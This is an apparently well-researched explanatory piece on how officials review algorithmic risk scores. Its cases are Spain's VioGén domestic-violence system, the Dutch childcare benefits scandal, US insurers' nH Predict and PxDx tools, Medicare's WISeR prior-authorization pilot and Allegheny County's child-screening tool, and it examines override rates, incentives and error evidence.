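VioGén is a police system for estimating whether a man will attack his partner or former partner again. The interior ministry launched it in 2007, and police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. By January 2025 officers had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025).

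After a woman reports an assault, an officer interviews her and completes a form of about 35 to 39 items, depending on the version. The officer can also draw on witnesses, documents and police databases. The items cover the violence, the man's behaviour and the woman's circumstances. The police manual *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020) lists items such as earlier breaches of court orders and attacks on other people or animals in the past year. A formula weights the answers and converts the total into a risk level. One of its designers called it a "simple algorithm", but the ministry has not released the weights.

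Until 2025 there were five levels, as the Ministerio de Igualdad's *Atención policial* records: "not observed" (often translated as negligible), low, medium, high and extreme. Each had its own police measures:

| Level | Typical protection |
|---|---|
| Negligible or low | Occasional checks, mainly follow-up calls |
| Medium | A further police assessment within 30 days |
| High | Police follow-up within a week, and sometimes an escort |
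| Extreme | Round-the-clock police protection |

The follow-up times come from the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. Lina reported her former partner in Benalmádena in January 2025, and VioGén rated her risk as medium. A court refused her a restraining order. Three weeks later she died in a fire at her home, before her follow-up was due, and police arrested her former partner.

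### Where the 95% comes from

Officers accept VioGén's risk score about 95% of the time, but that figure may rest on a single study from 2014, before the ministry changed the form in 2019 and 2025. The BBC and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) both trace the figure to that study. Officials gave the same figure to The New York Times for a 2024 investigation, and Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, also includes it.

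The remaining 5% may all be increases, because AlgorithmWatch describes the officer's power as one of increasing the score by hand. If officers can only raise a score, they can protect a woman whom the formula has underrated, and they cannot take protection away from one whom it has rated correctly. They also cannot correct a score that is too high, so some police hours would go to women who need them less, and the statistics would count an officer who thinks a score is too high as agreeing with it. Nobody can raise a score that is already "extreme", the highest level.

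Other accounts conflict with a rule that officers may only raise scores. Del Pozo Pérez (2023), in *Actuaciones del Cuerpo Nacional de Policía en violencia de género*, discusses a September 2020 ruling in which Spain's National Court held the interior ministry liable for failing to protect a woman whose husband killed her. By her account, the algorithm rated the risk as low and the officers recorded it as "not observed". The Times describes what appears to be the same case, the killing of Stefany González Escarraman in 2016, but says that VioGén itself produced the lowest rating. If Del Pozo Pérez is right, officers at that time could lower a score, or at least record a lower one.

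Even when officers are only allowed to raise a risk score, they can lower it by leaving a box unticked. According to Del Pozo Pérez, the ruling established that the officers had left out facts that would have produced a much higher rating. The husband had a record of gender violence. The couple's children were present during the assault, and the woman said that he had also abused her sexually. The judge should have provided a second opinion, but repeated the officers' errors by relying on the police rating and the husband's supposedly clean record when refusing a protection order.

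Judges do not have to defer in this way. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, who hears such cases in Málaga, told the BBC that she sometimes grants orders to women whom VioGén rates as negligible or low risk, and sometimes sees no danger in cases it rates medium or high. Researchers have not studied how often judges across Spain do the same.

Spanish officers have different reasons for accepting a score than Polish clerks did. A higher rating commits the police to more work, and in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. Officers with little training in partner violence may also reasonably trust the formula more than their own impression. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on such systems, told the Times that VioGén "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing a victim's needs. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, argues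 that officers also anchor on the score, so the first rating they see affects how they interpret everything else. That is plausible, but overwork or honest agreement could also explain the 95% figure.

The police interview may matter more than the power to override the score. A woman whom the Times calls Luz repeatedly received a low rating because she was afraid and ashamed to tell officers everything, and knew some of them personally. After a specialist lawyer helped her, her rating rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection. Police interviewed Lobna Hemid near Madrid in 2022, when she was tired and wanted to go home. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, told the Times that officers never interviewed them. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later.

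### The women VioGén scored as low risk

The Times examined judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after an assessment. VioGén had rated 55 of them, or 56%, as negligible or low risk. The ministry said partners or former partners had killed 247 assessed women since 2007, but it declined to release their scores. Sanz Gallardo gives the figure as 55 of 247, which combines the Times's count of low and negligible ratings with the ministry's total.

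The scores appear to be related to danger, even though 56% of the 98 women killed had been rated at the two lowest levels. Most women get a low score, and in 2024 those two levels made up 83% of active cases. If the ratings had nothing to do with danger, about 81 of the 98 women would have been at those levels, but only 55 were. The other 43 had been rated medium or higher, as were 17% of active cases, which suggests that women with those ratings were killed nearly four times as often as the rest. The comparison is rough, because the deaths are from earlier years than the active cases and the reports did not cover every killing. Police protection may also have prevented some deaths among women with high scores, in which case the ratings were better than the comparison implies.

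The ministry instead argued that some of the killings took place more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner. It also pointed out that only about 0.03% of the women in the system had been killed, which makes homicide very difficult to predict.

Since 2019, VioGén has used the ministry's own homicide scale alongside the ordinary score, and the scale can raise a woman's rating automatically. *La valoración policial del riesgo del homicidio de pareja en España* reports a sensitivity of 84%, which is the share of homicide cases that the scale flags, and a specificity of 60%, which is the share of other cases that it does not flag. Of the cases it flagged, 19% were homicides. These figures imply that about one in ten cases in the sample was a homicide.

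At the ministry's rate of 0.03%, about 3 of every 10,000 women in the real system would be killed. The scale would flag two or three of them, along with roughly 4,000 women who would not be killed, so about 1 in 1,600 flagged women would die. No police force could guard all the flagged women around the clock, and an officer who tried to pick out the few in mortal danger would need information that the form does not contain.

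Assaults are more common than homicides, so rarity is a weaker excuse for failing to predict them. About 14% of women rated low risk, and 8% of those rated negligible, reported further harm. An attack does not by itself prove that a low rating was wrong, since some women rated low risk can be expected to suffer further harm. But a woman told that her risk is "negligible" would probably not guess that it means about 1 in 12. Eticas found that only 35% of women knew their score.

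The ministry also credits VioGén with reducing repeat attacks from 40% of cases to about 15%. But Spain's 2004 law on gender violence introduced other protections for women, so the fall does not measure the effect of the software alone, let alone that of the officers who review its scores.

### VioGén 2, and what a 5% override rate can mean

There is some evidence that VioGén is accurate. A 2017 study by the ministry's own team found an "area under the curve" of between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the probability that a randomly chosen woman who was attacked again had a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who was not, and guessing would give 0.5. Officers who accept most ratings from such a tool may often be right to do so.

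The 2019 change of form counts against reading the 95% as proof of that. After the new form was introduced, the number of high-risk ratings almost doubled and extreme ratings also rose. Either the old form underrated the risk to many women, or the new one overrates it. If officers had been thoroughly correcting ratings that were too low, the new form would have had fewer left to raise. But the ministry may simply have decided to accept more false alarms.

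VioGén 2 took effect on 30 June 2025. It abolished the lowest rating, "negligible", leaving four levels, each with compulsory measures, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025). Officers must enter more information about each woman, and some women receive a personal protection plan, as The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports. More thorough forms could prevent mistakes like those in the Escarraman case if officers have time to complete them. Abolishing the lowest rating does less if women who would once have received it are now rated low risk and get the same occasional phone call. The system is still expanding, and in June 2026 the Balearic Islands agreed to connect their own services to it, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Convenio entre la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad del Ministerio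 del Interior* (2026).

Outside researchers could check whether officers are right to accept the scores if the ministry released each case's original score, any change the officer made, the protection that followed and any later violence. Specialists could also reassess a random sample of low-risk cases without seeing VioGén's rating. If they found few women in greater danger, the officers' trust would look justified. The ministry did not take up Eticas's offer of a free, confidential audit. Juan José López Ossorio, who helped design VioGén and leads the ministry's research on gender violence, told the BBC that an external audit might endanger women whose cases are on file. That risk is a good reason to restrict access to the records, but vetted researchers could study them inside the ministry.

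### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. In 2013 it introduced a risk classification model trained on past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. The model scored new applications, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores.

The official had to decide whether something was wrong but received no explanation of the score, according to Amnesty International's investigation *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). If an unusual number of childcare hours had raised the score, for example, an official who knew this could have asked for one invoice. Without a reason, the official had to search the whole file or ask the parents to prove everything. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions doesn't give its staff reasons either, but it mixes some low-risk requests into their queue.

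Because officials saw only that a file was high-risk, and not why, they also could not object that the applicant's nationality had contributed to the score. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as a risk indicator from March 2016 to October 2018. It ruled this unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

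### Harsh law and human fraud hunts

The model influenced whom officials checked. How much parents owed depended on how the tax authority interpreted the law. The authority could reclaim the entire allowance if parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs.

Suppose a couple's childcare cost €12,000 in a year. They received a €10,000 allowance and had to pay the other €2,000 themselves, but could prove they had paid only €1,500. A proportionate rule would have reduced their allowance somewhat, but under the all-or-nothing rule they had to repay all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Until then, an official who fully understood the model and checked the file carefully could still have ordered a repayment that ruined the family.

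Many parents came under suspicion without the use of the model. The tax authority set up an anti-fraud team in 2013, after a scandal over Bulgarian gangs that had claimed Dutch benefits. In the team's best-known case, officials themselves singled out a childminding agency in Eindhoven as suspect and stopped the allowances of around 300 families who used it, before establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. An explanation of the risk score would not have helped these families, though reviewing each file separately might have.

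The official inquiries placed most of the blame on people and institutions. A government-appointed committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner found "institutional bias" in the treatment of parents in the Eindhoven case. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The report criticised ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month.

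If officials seldom cleared the families that the benefits model flagged, the model might have been good at finding real faults, or it may have become good at finding parents who struggled with paperwork. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a missing receipt could be enough to make an application "incorrect", and the model learned from such labels. To distinguish these explanations, auditors could take a random mix of flagged and unflagged applications, hide the scores, and have officials reassess them under the proportionate rule that the court adopted in 2019.

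## Insurance coverage: staff targets, fast sign-off and appeals

A Polish clerk who changed a jobseeker's profile had to type a justification and risked trouble with a supervisor. American health insurers can put much more pressure on the people who review their software's output. The insurers set the reviewers' caseload, measure their performance and keep the money they save by refusing claims.

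Insurers pay only for care they consider medically necessary. They may check this before treatment ("prior authorization"), during a long stay in a facility, or after the bill arrives. If an insurer wants to refuse care on medical grounds, a clinician usually has to approve the refusal, because of the insurer's contract, the rules of a public programme or, in some states, a law. This gives the clinician formal authority over the refusal, but the clinician needs time to use it.

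Suppose a doctor works eight hours a day and needs 10 minutes to read a file properly. The doctor can read 48 files a day. If 480 cases arrive each day, the doctor can read only a tenth of them and must sign the rest unread. If the doctor would notice 80% of the wrong refusals in the files they read, they will catch only 8% of the wrong refusals overall.

### How nH Predict enters a coverage decision

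Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme, mainly for people over 65. About half of those eligible get it through Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the coverage and the government helps pay for it. UnitedHealth is the largest of these insurers. Since July 2019, naviHealth, a company UnitedHealth bought in 2020, has managed the care of many of UnitedHealth's members after they leave hospital.

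naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how a patient's recovery will go from the records of earlier patients. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth write in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that it compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million. The output includes an expected length of stay in a nursing facility, the amount of therapy, the risk of a return to hospital and the help the patient will need at home.

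The company set out how its staff use these estimates in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026):

1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, follows the patient's stay. The coordinator uses nH Predict to help choose the dates on which to review it.
2. On each date, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician.
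3. The medical director decides whether the patient still meets Medicare's criteria. Broadly, the patient must need skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day, of a kind that only a nursing facility can practically provide.

Coordinators cannot refuse coverage. UnitedHealth says that medical directors make every refusal without relying on nH Predict, and that coordinators use their own judgment to set review dates. The company describes the software as a guide for planning a patient's care and discharge.

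Even if all of that is true, the prediction can affect who loses coverage. For example, two patients in the same condition might each need 25 days, while the software predicts 16 for one and 22 for the other. If the coordinators schedule reviews by those predictions, the first patient faces a possible refusal six days earlier. A doctor who assesses both patients fairly but sometimes makes mistakes then has more opportunities to make one about the first.

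About 1,500 coordinators handle continuing stays, and about 122 medical directors decide the cases that coordinators refer. That is roughly 12 coordinators for each doctor, and the doctors also rule on prior authorization requests. UnitedHealth's filing does not include the number of cases per doctor, so these figures are not enough to calculate how long a review takes.

### The alleged 1% target

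In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth had pressed staff to follow the nH Predict software. The plaintiffs cite their reporting to allege that the company set a target of keeping nursing facility stays within 1% of the days the software projected, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. No court has found either allegation to be true. UnitedHealth replies that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. That could be true even if coordinators had a target, since coordinators do not refuse coverage.

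A 1% margin on each stay would leave almost no room for judgment, since it amounts to less than five hours on a 20-day stay. If insurers count whole days, any stay shorter than 100 days would have to match the prediction exactly. Managers might instead have applied the target to a coordinator's average. The coordinator could then approve five extra days for one patient, but would have to cut five days from other patients' stays.

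Such a target would penalize disagreement by the coordinator, the person best placed to notice that a patient is recovering slowly. A coordinator who approves more days misses the target, while referring the case to a medical director leaves a chance of meeting it and makes someone else responsible for the refusal.

A 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. That fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth also brought its own coordinators, doctors and review procedures, so the increase cannot be attributed to the software alone. The denial rate also does not measure how many of the additional denials were wrong.

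### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, 91, fell and fractured his leg and ankle in spring 2022. According to his estate's lawsuit, as Healthcare Dive reported in 2023, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing facility after two and a half weeks, against his doctors' advice. His family paid up to $14,000 a month until he died about a year later. The lawsuit, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, is a proposed nationwide class action with his estate as the first named plaintiff.

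In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, and the remaining question is whether it kept that promise. The answer depends on who made the decisions, not on whether Lokken needed another day of care or whether a doctor misjudged his condition.

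The most useful evidence may be about staff rather than software. On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over performance evaluations and pay records for coordinators and medical directors, along with all documents analysing or discussing nH Predict. If managers scored coordinators on how closely stays matched the prediction, the evaluations should show it. The company must also identify the staff involved in refusals for 300 members. The judge denied the plaintiffs the source code and the complete disciplinary records, though the disciplinary records might have been the most direct test of the claim that UnitedHealth punished staff for deviating from the prediction.

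By August 2026 the plaintiffs were arguing that members had paid too much for plans that lacked the promised human review. UnitedHealth wanted to add a defence under the "filed-rate doctrine", which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that UnitedHealth had raised this defence too late. Expert reports and the decision on whether the case could proceed as a class action were still to come.

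### Cigna's PxDx and the 1.2-second review

The insurer Cigna used a much simpler tool called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It looks up the code for a test or treatment on a bill and checks whether the diagnosis is one that Cigna accepts for it. It does not estimate anything about the patient. Cigna pays if the diagnosis is on the list; otherwise, the claim joins a batch of proposed refusals for a company doctor to sign.

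ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported in March 2023 that doctors signed these batches without opening patients' files. Internal documents indicated that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim.

The average of 1.2 seconds per claim could come from a doctor who thought for a minute and then refused 50 claims with one click, without looking at each one. A doctor working this way might notice that a whole batch looked odd, but could not learn that a particular patient had a good reason for an unusual test, because the reason would be in the unopened file.

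Cigna said that PxDx was a simple way to sort codes and speed up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, and that the check denied nobody care because it took place after treatment. This distinguishes PxDx from a decision to end a nursing facility stay, though a patient may still receive an unexpected bill. If the list is medically sound, automatic refusals might be defensible, with a doctor reading the file when someone objects. But then the doctor's signature on the first refusal adds no medical judgment, and the insurer should not present it as a review.

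Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that it refused claims in bulk instead of reviewing each one. Others sued in Connecticut. Cigna denies wrongdoing in both cases. *Pretending AI Tools Are Doctors Will Harm Millions on Medicare*, an article in The Contrarian, reported that courts had allowed patients' lawsuits against Cigna, UnitedHealth and Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, to go ahead, and that all three were at the stage of exchanging evidence. The article was written by a lawyer whose firm represents patients in those cases.

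### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The plaintiffs in the Lokken case say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. They base this on the share of refusals reversed on appeal, which they put at over 90% "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but have not yet proved it. They also say that only about 0.2% of members appeal. That figure comes from a study by KFF, a health policy research organisation, of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance.

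If both figures are accurate, patients appeal 20 of every 10,000 refusals and win 18 of those appeals, or 90%. The other 9,980 refusals remain unexamined, so the error rate across all refusals could be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unexamined refusal was right, to 99.98%, if every one was wrong.

Medicare Advantage members appeal more often than the plaintiffs' figure suggests. They appealed about 12% of prior authorization refusals in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to Center for Medicare Advocacy figures in Pain News Network's *Medicare Pilot Program Will Use AI*. The table applies both sets of figures to 10,000 refusals and assumes that every appeal was decided correctly.

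| | Complaint's figures | Medicare Advantage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 20 | 1,200 |
| Refusals reversed | 18 | 960 |
| Refusals never examined | 9,980 | 8,800 |
| Lowest possible error rate | 0.18% | 9.6% |
| Highest possible error rate | 99.98% | 97.6% |

Sixty times as many appeals barely narrow the range of possible error rates, because patients choose which refusals to contest. Patients with strong cases, or with relatives who can handle the paperwork, are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate among appeals higher than the error rate among all refusals. But some of the people with the strongest claims may be too ill to appeal. A reversal can also depend on records that the first reviewer never received, in which case the refusal was reasonable at the time.

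Estimating the error rate requires examining refusals that nobody appealed. A 2022 report by the health department's inspector general found that 13% of the refused Medicare Advantage requests it examined had met Medicare's rules. That is far below the plaintiffs' 90%, but it still leaves many people without care they were entitled to. Michigan's 93% reversal rate for MiDAS is more informative than the plaintiffs' figure because the state reviewed old findings without waiting for appeals.

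None of these percentages measures the accuracy of nH Predict itself. The software forecasts a number of days of care, and its error would be the difference between that number and the days the patient needed. A doctor's decision on coverage could be right or wrong whether or not the forecast was accurate.

An insurer also has less reason to be careful when few patients appeal. By the complaint's figures, the insurer would have to reverse fewer than 2 in every 1,000 refusals. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth asks for new medical records as soon as a patient wins, so that it can start the process again.

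### How a request passes through WISeR

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has seldom required prior authorization. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot of prior authorization in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers more than a dozen services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. One technology company handles the requests in each state.

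CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes the route a request takes:

1. The doctor sends the request and supporting records to the company, either directly or through Medicare's regional contractor.
2. The company dismisses requests that fall outside the pilot or lack basic details. It does not consider medical need at this stage.
3. It compares the remaining requests with Medicare's existing coverage criteria, using software and clinical staff. An approval is valid for 120 days.
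4. Before it refuses a request on medical grounds, a clinician must review it and confirm that it fails the criteria.
5. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise.

CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. Doctors can also skip prior authorization, treat the patient and send the bill, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

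The requirement for a clinician protects patients against automatic refusals and lets companies approve requests by software alone. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio company, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was.

A doctor who wants to use Medicare's formal appeals process has to provide the treatment despite the refusal, submit a claim and wait for Medicare to deny it, so someone has to risk paying for the procedure. A patient who goes without treatment creates no claim to appeal, so even a very low reversal rate in WISeR would be little evidence about refusals that stopped people from getting care.

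### How CMS pays the companies

CMS pays a company for refusals that are not later reversed. To calculate the payment, it takes the average amount Medicare spends when a patient has the service, subtracts an amount for claims Medicare would have refused anyway, and pays 25% of the rest, adjusted for quality.

Suppose a procedure typically costs Medicare $1,000 and the discount is 10%. The company earns $225 for a refusal that stands and nothing for an approval. If the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets it approved, or later wins an appeal, the company loses the fee. If the doctor gives up, the company can keep the fee even if the refusal was a mistake.

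Refusals also cost money, because a clinician has to review them. If, to use invented figures, that review costs $50 and a software approval costs almost nothing, refusing a doubtful request is profitable on average when the refusal has more than about a 22% chance of standing, ignoring the cost of resubmissions. This illustrates why the clinician requirement alone may not cancel out the incentive to refuse.

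CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that its safeguards discourage bad refusals. A company receives at most one payment per patient for a service, however often the doctor resubmits, and must cover the cost of every extra review. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot. The quality adjustment is a weaker deterrent. Low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%, or about $11 to $23 in the example, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained in a lawsuit against CMS.

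The payment formula applies to the company, so clinicians on a fixed salary, with enough time and no refusal target, might not be affected by it. EFF has questioned whether the pilot's clinicians have enough time and authority to override the software, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026). This concern is about the pilot's design, and EFF has not shown that a particular clinician was unable to disagree.

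### The agency's case for the pilot

CMS argues that traditional Medicare encourages unnecessary treatment because it pays doctors for each service. A doctor who is paid for an injection also has a financial interest in giving it, so removing the reviewer would not make the decision impartial. Knowles (2026) reports in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* that Medicare's payment advisers estimated the programme spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with minimal benefit. Some of these services also carry risks for the patient.

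The pilot leaves Medicare's coverage criteria unchanged and excludes emergency care. From July 2026, doctors could earn an exemption if they had submitted at least 10 requests and the company had approved at least 90% of them. Companies may set a threshold lower than 90% but not higher. The exemption could spare careful doctors the paperwork and give clinicians more time for the remaining cases.

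### Delays and refusals in the first months

EFF published about 1,000 pages of CMS records in September 2026 and more than 800 more in October. The first batch included a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in the second batch in which CMS confronted four of the six companies.

| Company and state | Problem raised by CMS in early 2026 | Company's written reply |
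|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility and said it had resolved most causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed a rushed start and technical faults that did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of refusals | None in the release |
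| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None in the release |

Many of these delays had little to do with anyone's medical judgment. Ohio doctors complained of long waits even though Innovaccer had planned to approve everything at first. One reported waiting more than six weeks for a tracking number. According to slides in Innovaccer and the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Model* (2026), the company was receiving 80 to 100 calls, voicemails and emails each weekday in mid-2026, and 70% of them were about the status of a request. The company said its workload was well above what it had projected.

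Delays affect patients even when treatment is eventually approved. Sen. Cantwell's office published figures showing that approvals at the University of Washington's medical system took 15 to 20 days in April 2026, up from one to three days before the pilot. Almost 100 of its patients were waiting for spinal injections. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) reported that Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, spent 10 hours on the road for one injection because he learned only during his first trip that he needed approval.

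Incomplete letters also make mistakes harder to correct. If the insurer doesn't tell a doctor that a request lacked a scan report, the doctor has to guess what was missing and may give up instead of sending the report.

Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. This high refusal rate does not prove that the refusals were wrong, because CMS chose these services believing that doctors overused them. Hanson notes that CMS's letters do not establish that patients lost necessary care. In feedback included in the September records, doctors describe patients crying in pain while they waited, but nobody has independently verified those accounts.

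The Texas figures are the closest thing to evidence about human review. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62% of requests there were approved on first submission, rising to 84% after physician review at Cohere Health, the state's contractor. So about 58% of the requests not approved at first (22 of every 38) were approved later.

If Cohere's doctors approved those 22 after the software failed to, they had effective authority. But if the patients' own doctors had sent in missing records, the first answer may have been correct on the evidence available. Cohere's chief medical officer expects approvals to rise as doctors learn what documents to provide, which suggests paperwork explains at least part of the difference. CMS could settle this by publishing how often clinicians reject the software's assessment when the file has not changed.

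CMS's audits could also provide the missing error rate if they include blind rechecks of a random sample of uncontested refusals. In a June 2026 letter, a group of House members asked CMS for data on approvals, refusals, dismissals, appeals and waiting times (Rep. DelBene's office, 2026).

### Who makes a WISeR refusal?

Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful spinal condition, had an injection refused three times. After the third refusal he learned that AI had been involved and was outraged that, as he understood it, no person had been involved. Under CMS's rules, a clinician should have reviewed each refusal. Either the company broke the rules or a clinician agreed with the software three times without Magnuson knowing. Magnuson cannot tell which happened unless the company discloses who reviewed his file and what they considered.

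Accounts differ on who makes the final decisions in the WISeR pilot. CMS says that licensed clinicians determine "all recommendations for non-payment", which leaves room for someone else to make the decision. Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* cites an unnamed engineer who said that CMS employees make the final determinations. The chief executive of Humata Health, the Oklahoma contractor, also suggested that CMS had authority over refusals. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for certain claims to the companies.

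The answer will matter more if the pilot grows. A June 2025 planning document lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulance transport as possible additions, and patients who need these may not be able to wait three days for a review. But Congress could end the pilot. In July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it, but a House committee had already approved a bill that would cut off the pilot's funding. That bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on December 11, 2026.

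## Child protection and bail: whether overrides improve decisions

CMS has not published how often clinicians in its pilot reject the software's assessment, so outsiders cannot judge whether those rejections are justified. Researchers have much better data on American child-protection workers and bail judges who use risk scores. Both groups disagree with the software far more often than the Polish clerks, who officially changed 0.58% of results, or the Spanish police, who changed about 5%. In one Pennsylvania county, workers closed about a third of the reports that the software had flagged most strongly. In one large city, judges departed from 18% of bail recommendations. The child-protection workers seem to have used their discretion fairly well, but most of the judges would have done better to follow the software.

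### The decision to investigate a family

American child-protection agencies receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year, many from teachers, doctors and police officers who are legally required to report. Staff have a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator ("screening in" the report) or close the report ("screening out"). The family may never learn about a report that is closed. Nationally, agencies investigate about half of reports.

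An unnecessary investigation can frighten children and stigmatise parents, but if staff wrongly close a report, the child may be hurt again or killed.

The person screening a report has the caller's account and the agency's records on everyone in the household, which can run to hundreds of items. In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to condense those records into one number. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe how the first version worked:

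1. One statistical model estimated the probability that the county would remove a child from home. Another estimated the probability that someone would report the child again.
2. The software converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covered a twentieth of the range, so 20 meant the riskiest 5%.
3. The worker saw a single number, the highest score from either model for any child in the report.
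4. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the software labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". The worker could still close it, but only with a supervisor's approval.

Despite the label, workers and supervisors investigated only 66% of the reports that carried it.

The county replaced this version in December 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Later versions predict only removal. The department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) explains that the county dropped the model for repeat reports because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

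### When the Allegheny tool showed the wrong score

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the software had been miscalculating scores. Some database queries returned zeros instead of the real figures, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. The researchers recalculated each score from the records and compared it with the one the worker had seen. Some differences were unrelated to the fault, because the county sometimes updated its information after the call about who was involved.

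The same team's longer study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, covers 10,946 reports up to December 2017 on which workers had a choice. By its counts, the worker saw the correct score in only 22% of reports. The score was too low in 53% and too high in 24%. Most of the errors were small, and about 10% of scores were off by more than five points. But even a small error could move a report across the threshold of 18:

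| | Flag shown | Flag not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Should have had the flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Should not have had it | 41 | 8,056 |

The software failed to flag 69% of the reports that qualified. Workers investigated the missed reports at about the same rate as the ones it flagged correctly.

Workers also seemed to recognise many families whose scores were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The results suggest that the workers chose well, since the county later provided services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

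The workers who made these apparently corrective overrides may not have noticed anything wrong with the software. They saw the score but not the figures behind it, so they could not see a false zero. They may have formed their own view by listening to the caller and reading the family's file.

A worker who ignored the software would also have passed this test, but there is evidence that the workers did not ignore it. After the launch, they investigated 77% of reports that qualified for a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%. Since most qualifying reports had no flag, the flag alone cannot explain the increase. Many of those without one still had a fairly high score, which may have led workers to investigate. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the tool may also have made workers pay more attention to family history in general.

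The results are harder to interpret because the fault did not affect families at random. A query that wrongly returns zero distorts the score most when a family has a long record. Families whose scores were too low were therefore probably unusual in other ways, and some of the calls about them may have been more alarming.

### False alarms and the supervisor's approval

Workers may have been worse at dismissing false alarms. In the 2020 study they investigated 57% of the reports that the software had wrongly flagged, compared with 66% of all flagged reports. The lower rate could mean that workers recognised some of the false flags, but the wrongly flagged families were also at lower risk, so one would expect fewer investigations even if the flag had some influence.

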